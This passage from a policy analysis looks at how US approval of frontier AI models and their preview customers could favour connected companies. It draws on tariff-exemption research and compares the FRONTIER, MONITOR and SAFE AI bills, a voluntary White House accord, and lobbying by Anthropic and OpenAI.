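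Nobody can test whether politics affected the list of GPT-5.6 customers, because the names are secret. The House members who questioned the June order asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" Commerce had applied and requested an answer by June 26, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named no standard in his June 26 letter restoring Mythos 5 to chosen organizations. In August, several senators told the administration that a predictable review process requires legislation, in a letter posted by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026).

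Secrecy is bad for honest officials too. If they chose the 20 companies for good reasons, they have no way to show it.

### Tariff exemptions and campaign donations

The best evidence on case-by-case approval comes from President Trump's first term. In 2018 his administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let American companies apply for exemptions, product by product. The US Trade Representative, the president's trade negotiator, ran the process and said an exemption was more likely if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if the product wasn't available outside China, or if it wasn't strategically important to China.

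Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 7,015 applications, of which 1,022 succeeded. They matched each application to the company's campaign contributions and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, then estimated how these affected its chance of approval using a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Because the donations came at least two years before the tariffs, companies couldn't have made them to win an exemption.

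| Change in a company's political spending | Change in its chance of approval |
|---|---|
| More donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| More donations to Democrats | −3.40 points |
| More lobbying | +2.15 points |

Each row shows the effect of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ. The average chance of approval was 14.6%, and one standard deviation of Republican donations raised it by about a quarter. Fotak put that amount at just $35,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds* (2024).

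An exemption was worth far more than that. When a company won one, its share price rose about 0.55% more than expected over five days, which added roughly $51 million to the value of the median company. Raising the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points was therefore worth about $2 million. The researchers estimate that all successful applicants together gained $57 billion, although 1,022 times $51 million is about $52 billion.

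Better applications don't seem to fully explain why donors succeeded more often. Companies that met the official criteria did have more success, but the donation effect remained when the researchers looked only at cases where several companies had asked for an exemption on the same product and received different answers. It also remained when they excluded the industries that donated most. The penalty for donating to Democrats is especially hard to explain by application quality. The study can't rule out every hidden difference between companies, because donations weren't random.

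Similarly, *Section 301 and politics* (Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, 2024) found that approval was about 10% more likely in counties where the Republican vote share was 10 points higher.

Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approval in a separate Commerce Department program that granted exemptions from steel and aluminum tariffs. This may be the most useful result for AI policy. According to Lehigh University, where one of the researchers works, that program was more transparent, and both Congress and the department's inspector general oversaw it. The two programs differed in other ways, so oversight may not be the only reason for the different results, but the contrast is encouraging. The finding is also relevant because Commerce is the department that restricted Anthropic's models.

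### How well the tariff evidence transfers to AI

The China tariff program resembles the customer lists of 2026. In both, officials decided company by company, approval was valuable because competitors might not get it, and applicants had little recourse. The AI process was even less open, since the trade office had at least announced its criteria.

Importers applied to the government themselves, while AI developers seem to have suggested most of the customers on their lists. A developer would normally choose companies for its own commercial or security reasons, which leaves officials less room to favor their friends. But a developer that wants quick approval might suggest companies it expects officials to like, and political influence would then be almost invisible.

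The tariff study also covered far more approvals than the 20 on the GPT-5.6 list. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending there would have been 94 fewer approvals, or about 9%. If politics distorted the GPT-5.6 list to the same degree, it would account for about two of the 20 companies. Researchers couldn't reliably detect an effect that small even if OpenAI published every name. The tariff study is therefore a good reason to put safeguards in place, but it provides very little evidence about whether any company on the 2026 lists got there through connections.

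### What each safeguard would cost

Publishing the threshold for review would let developers know in advance which models officials can hold up. It would also make it harder for officials to single out a company for a review that its competitors avoided. Defenders of secrecy point out that a public threshold goes out of date quickly and that developers can aim just below it. A threshold limits favoritism only if it is precise enough that even people who dislike each other would measure it the same way. The trade office's criteria were public, but "harm to American interests" can mean almost anything.

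A deadline would stop officials from blocking a company by never answering. It would also shorten the time that approved companies have exclusive access to a model. Executive Order 14409 limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no time limit on the preview that follows. It is hard to decide what should happen when a deadline passes. Automatic release could let out a dangerous model that understaffed testers hadn't finished checking, but automatic refusal would still let officials block a company by not answering. One compromise would be to release the model unless a named senior official signs an extension and explains it.

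Written reasons for each decision would let a rejected company compare its treatment with a competitor's. Writing them would take staff time, and some would contain secrets about a model or the government's tests. Officials could publish a short version and send the full one to an inspector general and congressional committees, but they might still write the same vague paragraph every time. Disclosure also wouldn't be enough to prevent favoritism. Well-connected companies kept winning tariff exemptions even though investors seem to have known which applicants were likely to succeed. Share prices barely moved when a well-connected applicant won an exemption, but rose about 2% when an unlikely one did.

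Court review would let an excluded company appeal to someone other than the officials who excluded it, but its value depends heavily on when the judge gets involved. If a judge has to agree before the government can restrict a model, the model may stay on sale during the case. If the judge reviews the restriction afterward, it may end before the judge rules, as could easily have happened in June. With a temporary order that expires after a couple of weeks unless a court extends it, delay would hurt the government rather than the company. Judges would still struggle with the technical evidence, and a company that expects to need the same officials' approval next year may not want to sue.

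Independent testers could take over much of the technical judgment, leaving officials less room to invent problems. But the developer usually pays the testers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that unlicensed testers would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point," as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Licensing could prevent that, but officials would then decide which testers get a license. If only a few qualify, a new developer might also have to wait behind Anthropic and OpenAI to be tested.

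Approving whole classes of users would do the most to remove the commercial advantage. For example, officials might clear every bank that meets a published security rule instead of a list of named banks. Competitors would then get the model on the same day, so none would profit from the others' exclusion. However, a class will include some careless companies that an individual review might have caught, giving thieves more chances to steal a login. Officials could also define a class so narrowly that only their favorites qualified, but this favoritism would be easier to spot in a published rule than in a secret list of names.

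Regulating companies instead of models would mean checking how a developer tests, secures and monitors its work, then letting the developer decide on each release. Officials would have fewer decisions they could trade for favors, and customers wouldn't need approval. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model by accident. The rules would also cost a small developer more relative to its sales, and an official who could suspend a whole company would have more power over it than one who could hold back a single product.

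None of these safeguards works well alone. Approving classes of users rather than individual companies and setting firm deadlines would do the most to reduce what companies gain from approval, while written reasons and outside oversight would make abuse easier to find. In an emergency, officials probably need to act before they can fully explain their decisions, so an automatic end date is especially important for those decisions.

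### Three bills and a voluntary accord

Congress had passed none of the three main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. AI legislation has generally moved slowly, and none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). All three main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

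| | Who tests models | Is approval needed before release? | Main opening for favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No, but the government could block a model | Licensing the testers and using emergency powers |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Yes | Delaying or refusing a license |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards | Setting limits for individual companies |
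| White House accord | Auditors that companies hire | No | Little official discretion, but big companies set the standards |

The revised FRONTIER Act comes from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. She introduced the original in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

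The July version contained several useful protections. A developer would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could enforce the penalties as well as the federal government. State enforcement matters because officials can also favor a company by ignoring its violations, and a federal administration would find it harder to protect a friend if a state could bring the case.

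The emergency power was also limited, letting the Commerce secretary suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. If the Fable 5 problem was as minor as Anthropic said, the June order would probably not have met that standard.

In other details from July, the regulator would license the testers, and Congress' watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether they remained independent of the companies they checked, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Another commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, says the new office's duties include granting these licenses and revising the thresholds for who must comply. The office could therefore update the rules without waiting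 for Congress, but it could also move a threshold to catch one company or spare another, unless the law required it to explain the change.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That describes the power it would create reasonably well, but a law could add the public rules and appeals that were missing in June. Without a firm deadline, officials could help one developer by reviewing its competitor slowly. Independent testing should limit this, because officials would have to explain why they were holding back a model that had passed.

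The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The Commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would provide due process and limit the emergency power to a "serious and immediate danger."

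Two parts of the SAFE AI Act draft could give officials wide discretion. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, so the government might be able to halt models for a year and a half before its safety standards applied. That is close to the situation in June 2026. The draft would also let CAISI, Commerce's testing center, make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." A common limit would be much safer than limits that differed between developers, because a looser one could be worth billions to the company that got it.

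The draft's liability rules have the opposite effect. They would make developers pay when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. A court would decide each case after the harm, and no official would need to approve anything in advance. However, the rules would not protect anyone from the first accident, and a small developer may not be able to pay for the damage.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which also guards against favoritism because federal officials couldn't exempt a company from a state's rules. But the bills cover whether a developer can release a model, and none seems to include rules for choosing the first customers during a preview. That choice gave approved companies their advantage in 2026, so passing any of the bills might leave the problem in place.

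The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, avoids some of these problems because it gives officials no approvals to grant. President Trump, who now calls AI "super intelligence", signed it on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of the results.

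The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord's commercial risk comes from who writes the standards. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety practices, and the accord allows for turning these into law later. They could easily settle on practices that suit a company with thousands of employees, which a startup would then have to copy. The outside audit is already becoming less optional, since the White House has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire their auditors. The consequences of missing the deadline are unclear, so the accord may work like the "voluntary" requests of June.

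### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic wants Congress to make it hard for the government to block a model. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that, according to a spokesperson, the bill reflected proposals Anthropic had been promoting since June.

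Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, Commerce could suspend a model only after persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

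Under this proposal, a president couldn't punish a developer by shutting off its product without first winning in court under a published threshold. This is probably the strongest protection against favoritism in any of the proposals, and it would have made Lutnick's private letter illegal.

The draft is much weaker as protection against dangerous models. The judge would not defer to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic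 risks. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

Anthropic had an interest in the bill it circulated. It had lost its best products for 18 days because of one private letter, and the draft would have protected it from another while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since a company whose products officials have just shut down has good reason to notice what is missing from the law. But a month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for legislation to slow the industry. A law that slows every developer tends to protect those already ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

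OpenAI's position on licensing is less clear. It once openly supported licenses for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS. In June the company objected to the government access process it had just accepted. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed the September accord, and he and Sam Altman have since called for standards to keep people "in control of the future," Hashim, Irwin and Ford report.

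These positions fit OpenAI's commercial interests fairly well. It can afford audits, technical staff and a license application, and those costs would burden a new competitor more. But government approval of each customer delays OpenAI's own sales, so the company would naturally prefer general standards to customer lists. Many people worried about favoritism would prefer them too, so the company's interest and the public's may overlap here.

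Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Lawmakers should welcome the companies' technical help, but the details of a proposal matter more than general support for regulation. Anthropic's draft showed that a company can sincerely ask for regulation and still propose rules that mostly restrain the regulator.

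### Would a formal license help newcomers?

A formal license would probably shrink the insiders' advantage among companies that want to use a frontier model. In 2026, a bank or software company needed a developer to notice it and officials not to object, and it didn't know the criteria for either. Published rules would let a company check whether it qualified before spending any money. If the license covered only the developer, its customers wouldn't need to qualify.

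Anthropic and OpenAI have already been through several reviews, and that experience is more valuable if the process is secret. If the process were public, a newcomer could learn the same things from a document. But a license would also make a temporary cost permanent. A developer that can now release a model without asking anyone would need evaluators, lawyers and time before its first sale. Once investors had paid for all that, the company would have a reason to oppose cheaper rules.

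Experience elsewhere suggests that a license's design matters more than its existence. Licenses tend to protect insiders most when officials can limit the number of approvals or when applicants need someone already inside to vouch for them. In George Stigler's example, airline regulators could keep out new major carriers because they could decide that the market had enough airlines. FedRAMP opened up considerably when it replaced agency sponsors with measurable security tests. China requires a filing before public release, yet its register lists more than a thousand services.

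Exempting small developers would also help. PolicyRisk's summary of the July FRONTIER Act gives revenue thresholds of $50 million and $5 billion, with the heaviest duties above the second. A startup could therefore sell its first products before facing the full cost of compliance. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory with no sales could train a model as capable as Mythos. Adding a test of the model's abilities would cover such a laboratory, but it would also bring some small companies back under the rules.

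Congress could also make the licensing authority expire every few years unless renewed. Officials seeking renewal would need to show that the danger still justified it, and companies that had been kept out could argue their case. Regular renewal would suit a technology that changes this fast, though the largest developers would have the most lobbyists each time.
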